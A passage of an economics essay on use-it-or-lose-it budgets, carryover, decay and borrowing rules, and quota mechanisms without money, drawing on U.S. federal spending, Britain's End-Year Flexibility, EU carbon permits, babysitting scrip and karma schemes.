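A quota-setter can limit the saved balance with a cap on carryover or with decay, which removes a fraction of the balance at each reset. Canada's federal agencies, for example, can carry over up to 5% of their budgets, according to Liebman and Mahoney.

For example, an office might receive $1.2 million a year and regularly have $100,000 left at the end. Under a 5% cap, it can keep $60,000 the first year, and it will still buy furniture with the other $40,000. If it never needs the reserve, the cap is already full the next year, and it must spend the whole $100,000 or lose it. If the rule instead removes a fifth of the balance each year, the office keeps $80,000 at first, and its balance eventually levels off at $400,000, when the yearly loss equals the $100,000 it adds. The cap keeps the balance much smaller, but a dollar above it is worthless to the office,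 whereas decay always lets a saved dollar keep most of its value into the next year.

Decay still makes carryover much less valuable. Suppose the agent in the four-day example can carry over one unit, with a one-in-five chance of losing it at the reset. That risk lowers the last-day standard from 0.68 to 0.51 and removes about half of the improvement in daily earnings from carryover.

Borrowing has the same effect as carryover. Suppose units expire, but the agent may use the next period's unit early. An agent with no debt has two units available, like one that saved a unit under carryover, and an agent in debt has one, like one that saved nothing. The choices are the same from then on, so the borrower also earns 0.204 a day in the long run.

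| Rule | Lowest value accepted on day 4 for the last available unit | Value earned per day |
|---|---|---|
| Units expire | 0 | 0.185 |
| One unit can carry over, with a one-in-five chance of loss | 0.51 | 0.194 |
| One unit can carry over | 0.68 | 0.204 |
| Agent can borrow one unit | 0.68 | 0.204 |
| Unlimited carryover | 0.75 | 0.219 |

Carryover and borrowing differ if the arrangement ends early, because a saver will have used less than the quota-setter granted and a borrower will have used more. Borrowing also helps an impatient agent little, because the agent borrows at the first chance, stays one unit in debt permanently, and goes back to using one unit per period on whatever comes first.

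### Whether the legislature honours the savings

In all these cases the agent receives a new unit each period no matter how much it has saved, but a legislature can look at the saved balance and grant less.

Liebman and Mahoney add this possibility by extending their model of an agency over many years. At the end of each year,

next year's money = next year's budget + g(money left over).

If unspent money expires, g is always zero. With full carryover, g is simply the amount left over.

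In the model's first case, Congress can't commit to future budgets. Each year it works out how much money the agency should have in total and grants whatever is missing. If the right total is 10 and the agency has saved 2, Congress grants 8. The agency gains nothing by saving, so it spends everything by the end of the year, whether or not carryover is allowed. This happens even if Congress doesn't resent the savings, because the best budget it can set each year depends on what the agency already has.

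If Congress can commit to future budgets, the best rule is to give the agency the same budget every year, however much it has saved. The agency and Congress value the work equally, so an agency that keeps all its savings will save when Congress would want it to. This removes both the late surge in spending and the drop in quality. The remaining flaw is that the agency can't borrow when its needs exceed its savings.

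This second result depends on Congress knowing the agency's average needs. A balance then shows only that the agency needed less than usual that year, which is why, as Liebman and Mahoney point out, their model has no ratchet effect. A real legislature is less sure of an agency's needs, so a balance that grows every year is also evidence that the budget is too big. Promising to ignore that evidence could mean overfunding some agencies indefinitely, so commitment is probably both harder and less clearly desirable than the model implies.

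Liebman and Mahoney suggest two things that could help protect agencies' savings from Congress. One is Congress's reputation, because an agency that loses its savings once may never save again, and other agencies would notice. Congress could also leave the balances out of its standard budget tables, which would make them harder to find. That might work, but it would also make it harder for Congress to check what agencies do with their money, which is part of its job.

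### The Justice Department's exception

In 1992 Congress let the Department of Justice move leftover money into a fund for IT and similar projects. The department can put up to 4% of its annual revenue into the fund and has up to five years to use the money. It carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006.

Liebman and Mahoney compared the shares of contract spending that fell in the last week of the year.

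| | Non-IT spending | IT spending |
|---|---|---|
| Other agencies | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| Department of Justice | 9.3% | 3.4% |

At other agencies, the share of annual spending that fell in the last week was 3.6 percentage points higher for IT than for other spending, while at Justice it was 5.9 points lower for IT. The difference between the two, 9.5 points, is the estimated effect of carryover. Spending spread evenly over the year would put 1.9% in each week, so the year-end rush in IT spending at Justice had mostly gone.

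This is good evidence on the timing of spending. Better management alone can't explain the result, because Justice rushed its other spending as much as other departments did. But a study of one department can't rule out that Justice had unusual IT needs.

The non-IT figure also shows a limit of the scheme. Liebman and Mahoney warn that parts of an organisation will go on using up their money unless they can keep what they save. At Justice, any money an office saved on furniture would have gone towards another office's computers, which may be why the rest of the department still rushed to spend.

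The evidence on quality is very weak. Only 15 of the rated IT projects belonged to Justice, and only one of those began in the last week of the year. It had the highest rating of the 15. At other agencies, last-week projects scored an average of 1.9 points below the rest. Liebman and Mahoney report a statistically significant effect and caution that it comes from one agency and a small number of contracts. This caution is too mild, because the whole result depends on one good project. In the appendix to the published article, they estimate the effect at 2.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the statistical controls, and one of the six estimates isn't significant.

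The fund also drew the kind of criticism that agencies risk when they save. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn complained that the Justice Department was carrying over "unneeded and unspent money" every year instead of returning it to taxpayers.

### How much carryover might save

To estimate the gains for the whole government, Liebman and Mahoney simulated other rules in the version of the model fitted to federal data. In the published appendix, an agency with full carryover and a reliable Congress could do work of the same value with 13.4% less money, a saving economists call the compensating variation. If the agency could in effect borrow as well as save, it could do that work with 18.6% less.

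Much weaker rules achieve a large part of the gain.

| Rule | Share of the gain from full carryover |
|---|---|
| One extra month to use old money | 41% |
| Two extra months | 66% |
| Four extra months | 90% |
| Two-year budgets | 70% |
| Three-year budgets | 90% |
| A 25% chance that Congress honours the savings | More than half |

The published appendix lowers the figure for two-year budgets to 64% and leaves the others as they were.

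A one-month grace period prevents the September rush instead of moving it to October, because the new budget has arrived by then. An office that normally spends $100,000 a month and has $100,000 left in September can use that money for its October bills and keep its new grant intact, in effect carrying over the whole amount. A short grace period fails only when the leftover money exceeds what the agency would normally spend in that time. The grace period also makes clawback less likely, because Congress is usually late with its budgets and the agency will often have used the old money before Congress decides how much new money to grant.

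The 13% estimate is probably too high because it comes from a model in which unpredictable needs explain the entire surge. If procrastination causes part of it, agencies gain less from keeping a reserve and lose a useful deadline. Liebman and Mahoney also assume that agencies can't already save informally, for example by putting money into a contract and changing its purpose later.

Expiry may also encourage early effort, a benefit that their model leaves out. In *Use It or Lose It*, Khalil, Kim and Lawarree (2019) consider an official who can work to lower a project's cost. If unspent money expires, the official has one chance to get a low cost. If the budget can roll over, an official who gets a high cost can wait and try again, and so has less reason to work hard at the start.

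In the basic version of their model, the official chooses the chance q of a low cost, and more effort means a higher q. Let z be the chance the official would choose under expiry, which is larger when the official cares more about the project. With a second try available, the best choice is

q = 2z / (1 + 2z).

An official who would choose a 95% chance of success under expiry chooses only 66% under rollover. Two tries at 66% succeed 88% of the time, so expiry gives the better result. But an official who would choose 60% under expiry chooses 55% under rollover, and two tries at 55% succeed 79% of the time. The two rules break even when the official would choose about 87% under expiry. Khalil and colleagues conclude that expiry is best for highly motivated officials or large budgets. Their logic holds, but expiry is better only if officials would nearly always succeed at the first attempt,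 and in most public procurement they wouldn't.

### Savings with no money behind them

Britain tried carryover on a much larger scale. In July 1983 the Treasury conceded a first scheme, End-Year Flexibility, after departments pressed it to loosen their annual cash limits (Thain and Wright, 1990, *Conceding flexibility in fiscal management*). From 1999–2000, a later version let departments carry forward unspent money and add it to earlier balances. *End year flexibility*, by the Welsh Assembly's Members' Research Service, explains that the aim was to avoid the year-end rush.

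The Treasury didn't set any money aside for these balances. HM Treasury's *Action to tackle unfunded spending commitments*, a press release from July 2010, explains that the Treasury used each year's total underspending to pay that year's claims on earlier balances. Suppose the education department left £100 million unspent while the transport department claimed £100 million from earlier years. The Treasury would give education's unspent money to transport and credit education with £100 million. Education could use that credit later only if another department underspent or the Treasury found the money elsewhere. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *How effectively does government control its spending* makes the same criticism, that the Treasury credited underspends to departments and also effectively spent them.

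The departments had no firm right to their balances either, and the Treasury had to approve every withdrawal. HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure 2009–10 Provisional Outturn* (2010) calls the balances "a purely notional concept" that did not indicate how much a department could draw in any year.

The coalition government that took office in 2010 announced that about £9 billion of plans for 2010–11 relied on underspending or on the Treasury's emergency reserve. The previous year's figures support this claim, although the new ministers had an interest in making their predecessors look reckless. In 2009–10, departments had finished only £2.4 billion below their limits for near-cash running costs and £1.4 billion below their limits for capital. On 5 July the government cancelled £1.54 billion of the plans, including £1 billion at the Department for Education. Later that year it abolished End-Year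 Flexibility and cancelled the balances. The exception was Northern Ireland, where the Northern Ireland Office reported that the Treasury would honour about £217 million.

In 2010, departments lost whatever they had saved, so those that had spent everything each March lost nothing. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency expects this outcome when Congress can't commit to letting it keep its savings. The model doesn't fit perfectly, because it predicts that the departments would have saved nothing. Some of the underspending was probably a safety margin, since the Treasury could cut the next year's limit of a department that overspent.

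This history also weakens Baumann's use of the British rush as evidence of procrastination. Departments could carry money forward but couldn't count on getting it back, so an official who had saved for an emergency still had good reason to spend the money in March.

According to the Welsh Government, the Budget Exchange Mechanism replaced the old scheme from 2011–12. Under this more modest scheme, a department gives up an underspend before the year ends, and the Treasury adds the same amount to the department's next budget, up to a limit. The Treasury therefore knows in advance how much it will owe, but a department can't carry over an underspend it discovers on the last day.

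### Carbon permits

The European Union's carbon market went wrong in the opposite way, by forbidding companies to carry permits from its first phase, which ran from 2005 to 2007, into its second, which began in 2008. Companies must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Within the first phase, they could keep spare permits from one year to the next. They could also borrow from the next year's permits, because these arrived about two months before the deadline for covering the current year's emissions.

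In spring 2006, the first verified figures showed that companies had emitted less than their permits allowed. The price of a permit fell from about €30 to a few cents by late 2007, while permits for 2008 were selling for around €20.

A power company with spare permits in December 2007 was in the same position as the agent on day 4. Emitting another tonne cost it almost nothing, so it had no financial reason to run a cleaner but more expensive plant. A month later, emitting the same tonne would cost about €20, although the harm was the same. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that the month of its release hardly matters, which makes carbon permits unusually well suited to carryover. Carryover would be dangerous for a pollutant that harms people when it builds up over a city for a few days.

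The EU has let companies keep unused permits since 2008, and the price hasn't fallen to zero again. But by 2013, after the financial crisis had cut industrial output, companies had about two billion spare permits, roughly a year's emissions, and the price had dropped below €5. In 2019 the EU began to hold back new permits when the surplus was large.

As with the British clawback, the quota-setter responded to savings by granting less. But the EU reduced the supply to everyone and let companies keep the permits they had saved. Those permits became more valuable as permits grew scarcer, so companies that had saved gained from the cut. A quota-setter can respond to a growing stock of savings without discouraging saving, as long as the response doesn't penalize those who saved. That is easier with thousands of companies than with one agency and one legislature.

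### Splitting the savings

A legislature may let agencies keep only part of the money they save. Liebman and Mahoney argue that this is never the best policy. Suppose an agency can keep half of what it saves, and a dollar kept for next year is worth a dollar to it. The agency will spend a dollar now on anything worth more than 50 cents, even when society would gain more from paying off debt.

The argument holds when sharing is compared with full carryover, but sharing is still a large improvement over expiry. In the four-day example, a 49% chance of keeping an unused unit for one more period would raise the last-day standard from 0 to 0.28. In the simulations, even a 25% chance that Congress honours the savings produces more than half of the full gain. A guaranteed share of the money isn't quite the same as a chance of keeping all of it, but both give the agency a reason to save its last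 dollar. If Congress can't credibly promise full carryover, a split that it will respect may be the best rule available.

U.S. Congress' *Incentivize Savings Act* (2025), or H.R. 5438, is a pending bill that would let an agency keep 49% of its unspent money for one more fiscal year. Another 49% would go towards the national debt and 2% to staff retention bonuses, which could not exceed 10% of anyone's basic pay. The one-year limit would hardly matter, because the agency could spend the money it kept on the next year's ordinary bills.

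The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 25 votes to 19 on 4 February 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5438 Incentivize Savings Act*, an unofficial tracker. As of June 2026, the tracker listed no further action. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Protect Democracy (2026) and three other advocacy groups wrote to the committee to oppose the bill. Their most alarming objection is that the original text covers money that an agency "does not expend", which includes money it has committed but not yet paid. If an agency signed a $100 million building contract in September and had paid $10 million by the end of the month, it would have to put $44 million of the remaining $90 million towards the national debt while still owing the builder. The wording should be easy to fix. The House Oversight Committee's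 *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) describes the bill as covering money that an agency doesn't intend to spend, and Econ Standard, which supports the bill, also wants it to exclude committed money.

The bonuses are harder to defend, because agencies generally have a legal duty to use the money Congress gives them, and the bill would pay their staff more when they don't. An official could increase the bonus by refusing pointless furniture, but also by delaying a useful programme. Two cents on the dollar is a small incentive for an agency, but unlike the 49%, it goes to staff personally.

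Protect Democracy also warns that the bill could increase spending, because agencies could make new commitments with money that would otherwise have lapsed. That is true of money they would have left unspent. But the bill should reduce spending of money they would have rushed to spend in September, since about half of what they save would go towards the debt. The overall effect depends on which amount is larger, and neither side offers an estimate.

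Under one provision of the bill, if an agency left money unspent, neither it nor the President could request more for its next budget than in the previous request, adjusted for inflation. Protect Democracy points out that almost every agency ends the year with some balance, because overspending is illegal. The limit would therefore apply to nearly all of them every year. An agency that already has one dollar left loses nothing more by saving another, so the provision would do little to encourage agencies to use up their budgets. It would mainly stop them from asking for more money when their needs had grown.

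## Allowances as a substitute for money

The bonuses in the House bill would pay officials for needing less money. Many organisations that set quotas can't pay or charge the people who make requests. A hospital doesn't bill patients each time they call a nurse, and a university may not want its research groups to bid money for a shared computer. Both still have to tell urgent requests from trivial ones, and often only the person asking knows how urgent a request is.

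Suppose a research group can ask to use a university's computer every day. A day's use is worth 3 to the group if its work is important and 1 if it is routine, and the two are equally likely. Each day's use costs the university 2.25. The university also values the research, so it would like to lend the computer only on important days, for a net gain of 0.75 each time. A charge of 2.25 per day would achieve this. Without a charge, the group will call every day important. An average day's use is worth only 2, less than the 2.25 it costs, so the university would do better never to lend the computer than to lend it whenever the group says its work is important.

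### Making claims compete with each other

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows that a limit on claims can achieve much of what a price would. Suppose the university lets the group use the computer on two of the next four days. A false claim today uses up a day that the group may need later. The group does best to claim every important day while it has allowance left, and to skip routine days until its allowance covers every remaining day. From then on it claims every day, because even a routine day is worth 1.

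This plan leads to no mistakes on the first two days. On day 3 there is a 25% chance of a mistake, because the group may still have both units and use one on routine work, or may have used both and have none for an important day. On day 4 the chance is 50%, because the number of units left is unrelated to that day's work. The group makes a mistake on 19% of days on average, and the university gains 0.75 over the four days, half of what it could gain with a charge.

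In Jackson and Sonnenschein's version, the agent must make exactly the set number of claims, so the remaining quota determines the last claims. A group with an allowance could leave a unit unused, but it has no reason to. The same limit that keeps the group honest on day 1 therefore causes the burning on day 4.

A longer period helps. With 50 units for 100 days, only about 4% of days go wrong, and the university gets 89% of what it could gain by charging. The last day still has an even chance of going wrong, but it is a much smaller share of the period.

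Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a much more general result, for several people and any finite set of options. In one of their examples, two people vote on a series of yes-or-no questions, and each cares strongly about half of them. A simple vote can't break a tie in favour of the person who cares more, because both would say they care strongly. If each person may claim strong feelings on only half of the questions, they do best to save those claims for the questions they do care strongly about. As the number of questions grows, the share of false claims goes to zero. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound on the number of false claims but confirmed the theorem.

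### How many decisions it takes

A result about very long series of decisions says little about a quota of four days. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, work out how badly a quota can do with a limited number. If one agent reports one of m levels of need on each of K decisions, and knows all its needs at the start, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K).

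In the paper's example, a doctor with 100 patients, two levels of need and a suitable limit on painkiller prescriptions will give the wrong treatment to at most 5% of patients on average. Halving that maximum would take 400 patients. With five levels of need instead of two, the guarantee for 100 decisions weakens to 40%.

More levels make things worse because one mismatch can lead to several false reports. Suppose a grading curve requires an instructor to give one A, one B, one C and one D, but the four students deserve a B, a C and two Ds. The instructor could satisfy the curve with one false grade by giving a D student an A. But an instructor who prefers to give better grades to better students will raise three of them by one grade each, making three grades false.

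Ball and Kattwinkel also show that, with enough decisions, quotas can achieve exactly the same rules as prices. But setting a quota requires more information than setting a price. Any charge between 1 and 3 will make the research group ask only on important days, however common those days are, whereas a quota of 50 days in 100 works only if about half the days are important. Ball and Kattwinkel find that if a limit on prescriptions is set one percentage point below patients' need, fewer than 2% of a large number of patients will get the wrong treatment. This error is small, but adding more patients won't remove it.

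If the university based the quota on needs the group reported during a trial period, the group would exaggerate them. This is the ratchet effect with false reports in place of unnecessary spending. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no rule without payments can avoid this kind of problem across a range of possible needs, except where the agent would get its favourite decision anyway.

### A quota without a last day

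Since the mistakes come mostly at the end of the period, one remedy is to extend the quota over an endless series of periods. *Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) does this by fixing the total number of uses the agent can expect, with later uses counting for less.

Suppose both the university and the group value a day's use 10% less for each day they have to wait. A discounted quota then works like a savings account that pays 11% interest a day. A group that starts with five units has 4.44 the next day if it uses the computer and 5.56 if it doesn't, so waiting entitles it to more uses later. A group that reaches ten units can use the computer every day forever, because the interest replaces each unit it spends.

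This removes the deadline but not the incentive to hoard. An agent that learns its needs one at a time has reason to keep its most flexible claims for later, as Ball and Kattwinkel show with an extreme example. There are, say, ten equally common situations, each with one right decision. The agent cares about the decision only in situation 1, where it likes decision 1 best, then decision 2, and so on. In the other nine situations it picks the highest-numbered decision still available, to save the lower-numbered ones for the next time situation 1 comes up. At least 80% of the decisions are then wrong, however patient the agent is. This result depends on the agent's complete indifference in the other nine situations. If it had even a slight preference for the right decision, the mistakes would disappear as it became more patient, although possibly very slowly.

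### An entitlement to claim units in a row

In *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2020) look for the best possible rule rather than one that works well in the long run. They consider one agent whose need is either high or low, and a quota-setter who can commit to a rule in advance but never learns what a unit was worth.

In this solution, the agent has an entitlement, which is the number of units it may claim in a row without having to justify them. Each day the entitlement drops by one, and the agent can take that day's unit. If the agent skips the unit, the quota-setter extends the entitlement by just enough that an agent with low need doesn't mind skipping.

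In the computer example, a routine day is worth 1 to the group and a future day is worth 2 on average. To make up for the group giving up a routine day, the university therefore needs to add only half a unit, meaning a 50% chance of getting the computer. If the university applies the rule to the four-day problem, without discounting, its best starting entitlement is 2.5 units. The entitlement drops to 1.5 if the group uses the computer on day 1 and to 2 if it doesn't. The university's expected gain rises from 0.75 under the fixed quota to 0.99, but this is still well below the 1.5 it could gain with a charge.

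A fixed quota does worse because it rewards the group too much for waiting. A group that gives up a day worth 1 keeps a whole unit, which it may later use on a day worth 3. Under Guo and Hörner's rule, the total number of units also depends on what the group reports. A group that claims every day gets 2.5 days on average, and one that forgoes the first three has only one day left. A fixed quota would give each group two days.

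Over an endless horizon, with the same 10% daily discount as before, the entitlement changes like this.

| Units the group can claim in a row | After it uses the computer | After it forgoes the day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 19 | 24.0 |
| 29 | 28 | No limit |

The additions grow because the university puts them at the end of the entitlement, and a group that already has 20 days to claim cares little about later ones. Once the entitlement falls below about 6.6 units, it keeps shrinking even if the group goes without the computer.

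### Why it ends at zero or infinity

The group uses up its entitlement if it has a long enough run of important days, and it then never gets the computer again. After a long enough run of routine days, the entitlement becomes infinite and the group can use the computer every day for ever. Guo and Hörner call such an agent "tenured". One of these two outcomes is bound to happen eventually.

When needs on different days are independent, the odds of the two endings depend only on the values and the cost. If h and l are the high and low values and c is the cost, the chance of ending at zero divided by the chance of ending at infinity is

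((c − l)/l) / ((h − c)/h).

In the computer example this ratio is 5, so the group has a five-in-six chance of eventually losing the computer and a one-in-six chance of keeping it permanently. If the computer cost 1.5 a day instead of 2.25, the chances would be equal.

Both endings are bad for the university, but it has no better way to get honest reports from the group. It can reward or penalise a report only by changing how often the group gets the computer later, and each reward or penalty moves the entitlement closer to one of the two ends. Under this rule, the university lends the computer on exactly the right days for as long as it can, and all the mistakes come afterwards. Guo and Hörner note that in a related model with payments, decisions get better over time instead of worse.

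This is harder when needs persist. A group with routine work today cares less about getting the computer tomorrow if it expects routine work then too. The university must therefore promise it more, which moves the entitlement faster towards zero or infinity. Guo and Hörner illustrate the problem in a two-day example with the same values and cost and no discounting.

| Chance that tomorrow's need is the same as today's | Chance of getting the computer tomorrow after forgoing it today | Net gain with a fixed quota of one day | Net gain under the best rule |
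|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 63% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 71% | 0 | 0.07 |
| 90% | No offer | 0 | 0 |

A net gain of zero means the university does best never to lend the computer. At 80%, a fixed quota already produces no net gain but the better rule still produces some, and at 90% neither rule produces any. Over a longer horizon, it helps that the university adds units at the end of the entitlement, because the group's need today is a weaker predictor of its need several weeks from now.

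The rule is hard for the quota-setter to keep. Once a group's entitlement has reached zero, both sides would gain from starting again, and a university with an important project waiting will be tempted to do so. A group that expects to be forgiven has less reason to be honest. Guo and Hörner discuss a version that neither side would have reason to renegotiate, in which the entitlement can't fall below a certain level. That seems much closer to what a real institution could enforce.

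*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (Li and Chen, 2026) studies a quota-setter that can verify an agent's need at a cost. The best rule in this setting uses one threshold to decide who may join the queue and another to decide who gets the next unit, and both depend on the state of the queue.

### What this suggests about periodic resets

None of these papers studies an allowance that renews on a schedule, so the rest of this part is inference.

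A reset prevents both of the endings that Guo and Hörner describe. A group that has used up its units gets more at the next reset, and no group can build up a permanent right to the computer. But a group gains nothing by forgoing a unit just before the reset, so it has no reason then to admit that its work is routine. A scheduled reset also solves part of the forgiveness problem, because the university has to refuse a group only until a date that both sides know and doesn't have to pretend that it will refuse for ever.

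The length of the period matters in two ways. A quota separates important claims from trivial ones only if the agent makes many claims before the reset, so an annual budget for thousands of purchases should work much better than an allowance of four visits. The period should also be much longer than needs last. If a group's work stays routine for a month at a time, a weekly allowance gives it little reason to save, because it will have no better use for the units before they expire.

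The half unit in the computer example also supports partial carryover. The group only needs to keep enough of its unused allowance to make waiting worthwhile. The right fraction depends on how much better the group's future uses are likely to be, which the quota-setter may not know.

### When savings are other people's income

With several research groups, the university has to compare their needs with each other as well as with the cost. *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) presents a rule for giving one resource to one of several agents in each period. An agent that wins today can expect less total benefit in future, and the others can expect more. With two agents, the loss compared with perfect information shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, where β is the value today of one unit of benefit next period. With budgets of claims, the loss shrinks no faster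 than the square root of 1 − β. If β is 0.99, 1 − β is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1, so the difference can be large, although the losses also depend on other constants.

Balseiro and colleagues compare their promises with scrip, an artificial currency that people can spend only within a particular system. Scrip is easier to run because members can trade it among themselves, but each person's savings then affect how much everyone else can earn.

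The best-known example is a babysitting co-operative on Capitol Hill in Washington, which *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977) used as a lesson about money. Parents paid each other in coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point many couples wanted to save coupons for future evenings out, so they went out less and offered to babysit more. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so saving became harder the more they all tried to do it.

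According to Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, the co-operative first tried requiring couples to go out a certain number of times. When that didn't work, it issued more coupons. Couples then had enough in reserve to feel comfortable spending, and babysitting picked up. But the supply of coupons kept growing until most couples had as many as they needed, and those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

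The couples hoarded coupons as insurance, like the office that saves for its boiler, rather than in response to a deadline, since the coupons never expired. Unlike the office's saving, their hoarding made it harder for others to save, because nobody else could earn a coupon that sat in a couple's drawer.

### How many coupons a system needs

In Kash and colleagues' model, one member at a time wants a service and pays a volunteer one coupon to provide it. A near-optimal strategy for each member is to volunteer only when they have fewer than a certain number of coupons. A member with none can't buy anything, so earning one is urgent. A member with plenty won't spend the next coupon for a long time, and may not think earning it is worth the work.

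Suppose a couple dislikes an evening of babysitting 60% as much as they enjoy an evening out, and they discount the future by 5% a month. An extra coupon is then worth earning only if they expect to spend it within about ten months. Couples who go out often will therefore want a bigger reserve than couples who rarely do.

Suppose all couples are alike and each volunteers until it holds four coupons. Kash and colleagues' formula for how coupons spread among members then gives these results.

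| Average coupons per couple | Requests that fail because the couple has no coupon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | None, but nobody will babysit |

More coupons help until every couple has all it wants, at which point the system stops working. Kash and colleagues call this a "monetary crash". In practice the crash would come before couples held an average of four coupons, because they are content with smaller reserves when coupons are easy to earn. The best supply is just below the crash point, which is risky to aim for if the organisers don't know exactly how much their members want to save. The supply also has to grow with the membership, because the effect depends on the number of coupons per person.

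Some people collect scrip for its own sake, far more than they could use. Kash and colleagues give the example of SETI@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to search for signals from space. Some volunteers returned fake results to climb the project's rankings. Such hoarding has the same effect as removing scrip from the system. If ten couples in a hundred held 110 of the 200 coupons, the other ninety would have one each on average, and 46% of their requests would fail instead of 20%.

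Hoarders also do some good, because they are always willing to work for another coupon and so keep the service going when everyone else has enough. Altruists, who work without payment, make ordinary members better off at first, but too many of them can cause a crash because nobody else needs to earn coupons.

Kash and colleagues also suggest letting members borrow. Members who pool their coupons can keep buying services after one of them runs out, which usually helps the rest of the system too, and loans would extend this benefit to everyone. A couple that can borrow in an emergency has less reason to hoard. The co-operative would need a way to deal with couples who borrow and then leave.

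### Karma

In the babysitting co-operative, members paid each other for work. A karma scheme uses similar credits to share something that nobody in the scheme produces, such as road space. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a motorway with fast priority lanes. Each day, drivers bid karma for access, and the highest bidders get in, up to the number the lanes can carry without slowing down. Winners pay either their own bid or the lowest winning bid. At the end of the day, the scheme shares all the karma they paid among the drivers. Drivers can't buy karma or sell it to each other.

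Suppose 100 drivers compete for 20 places in the fast lane each day, the price of a place is 10 karma, and the 200 karma paid is split equally among all the drivers. Each driver receives 2, so a winner loses 8 overall and everyone else gains 2. A driver who uses the fast lane one day in five breaks even. Karma therefore gives each driver an allowance of a fifth of the days, with no reset date, and lets the driver choose which days to use.

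The fast lane takes less karma when few people are in a hurry and more when many are, so a driver who can wait does best to save karma for a more urgent trip. Elokda and colleagues describe this as drivers playing against their future selves. The researchers prefer karma to tolls partly because people object to paying money for priority. Americans have nicknamed toll lanes "Lexus lanes", and New York's congestion charge began in January 2025, after decades of opposition, at $9 instead of the planned $15.

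Elokda and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, karma maximizes *Nash welfare*, which is based on the product of people's long-run benefits rather than their sum. Under this measure, a driver who values every trip ten times as much as another driver does gets no extra priority. This suits a scheme without money, where nobody can check whether one person's urgent trip matters more than another's.

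The possible gains are large. Suppose a fast trip is worth 5 on an urgent day and 1 otherwise, and one day in five is urgent. Giving out the 20 places at random would produce an average daily benefit of 36. If every place went to a driver in a hurry, the benefit would be close to 100. If a quarter of the places went to drivers who weren't in a hurry, it would still be about 80.

*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) analyses a similar scheme in which people spend credits in repeated contests for priority. It finds that self-interested bidding still achieves at least about 78% of the best attainable long-run result, a loss of at most a factor of 1.283. This applies to skilled bidders in a model, and real drivers will make mistakes.

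*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) tested karma on untrained people recruited online. Karma was significantly more efficient than random allocation in every version of the experiment. Nearly everyone benefited except the lowest tenth of participants, most of whom had dropped out and weren't bidding. Participants consistently bid too much when their need was low, and the results fell short of what perfectly strategic bidders would have achieved. Overbidding is the opposite of hoarding, so people may find it harder to save karma than the theory assumes. But a short online experiment with small stakes can't show how commuters would use a balance built up over a year.

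### Caps, decay and redistribution

Karma should be less vulnerable than the babysitting co-operative to a shortage of credits, because its prices can adjust. If half the drivers save their credits instead of bidding, the others can get into the fast lanes for less. A coupon always bought half an hour of babysitting, so the co-operative had to change the number of coupons instead. Kash and colleagues treat a change in the price of a service as equivalent to a change in the money supply.

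Sharing out the payments keeps karma in circulation, but it doesn't discourage hoarding. At a price of 10, a driver who stays at home for 100 days collects 200 karma, enough to use the fast lane on 25 days in a row. This does little harm on a road, because the scheme still admits only 20 drivers a day. A returning hoarder can push up the price but can't overload the lanes. On a server with unlimited carryover, however, saved requests can cause an overload.

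Without redistribution, agents who spend early cannot recover. In the template used by *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), each agent gets one budget of artificial currency for the whole series of decisions. An agent whose balance falls too low can no longer influence decisions, whereas a karma user who runs out can wait for the next day's share. Agents with a single budget therefore have a strong reason to save credits.

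A cap limits hoarding, but it also changes behaviour near the limit. A couple with as many coupons as the rules allow gains nothing by babysitting, so a low cap can cause the same shortage of sitters as an oversupply of coupons. It would also remove the benefit of hoarders, who babysit when nobody else wants to. In a karma scheme, a driver at the cap would lose the next day's share of karma, so they would probably bid even on a day when they were in no hurry.

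Decay has a more gradual effect. It has a long history with ordinary money. Lin and Lin (2026), in *RSDM*, describe medieval rulers' compulsory recoinage and the economist Silvio Gesell's stamp scrip as taxes on holding money. If babysitting coupons lost 5% of their value each month, the couple in the earlier example would babysit only if they expected to spend the coupon within about five months, instead of ten. They would hoard less but also stop babysitting sooner.

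A scheme can also redistribute what decay removes. Suppose the average driver has 10 karma and one has 50, and each month the scheme takes 10% of everyone's balance and shares it out equally. The driver with 50 loses 5 and gets back about 1. After a year without any trips or other payments, that driver's balance would be about 21. The same decay applies to a driver saving for a month of hospital visits and to one who just likes having a lot of karma, so the rate has to be low enough that drivers can still save sensibly for future needs.

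The strictest remedy for hoarding is to ban saving. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), buyers divide a fixed budget of credits among several items and can't save, exchange or transfer the credits. Each buyer's chance of winning an item equals that buyer's share of the credits placed on it. Buyers still have a reason not to waste credits, because a credit spent on one item can't help to win another. This works because all the items are available at the same time. If drivers could bid for only one day's lane, with credits that expired that night, they would bid everything they had whether or not they were in a hurry.

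## Allowances of risk in human affairs

A driver who bids karma that is about to expire on an unimportant trip takes a place in the fast lane from somebody in a hurry. Using up a risk allowance, such as penalty points, causes the harm that the limit was meant to contain, so it is bad when people use all of it.

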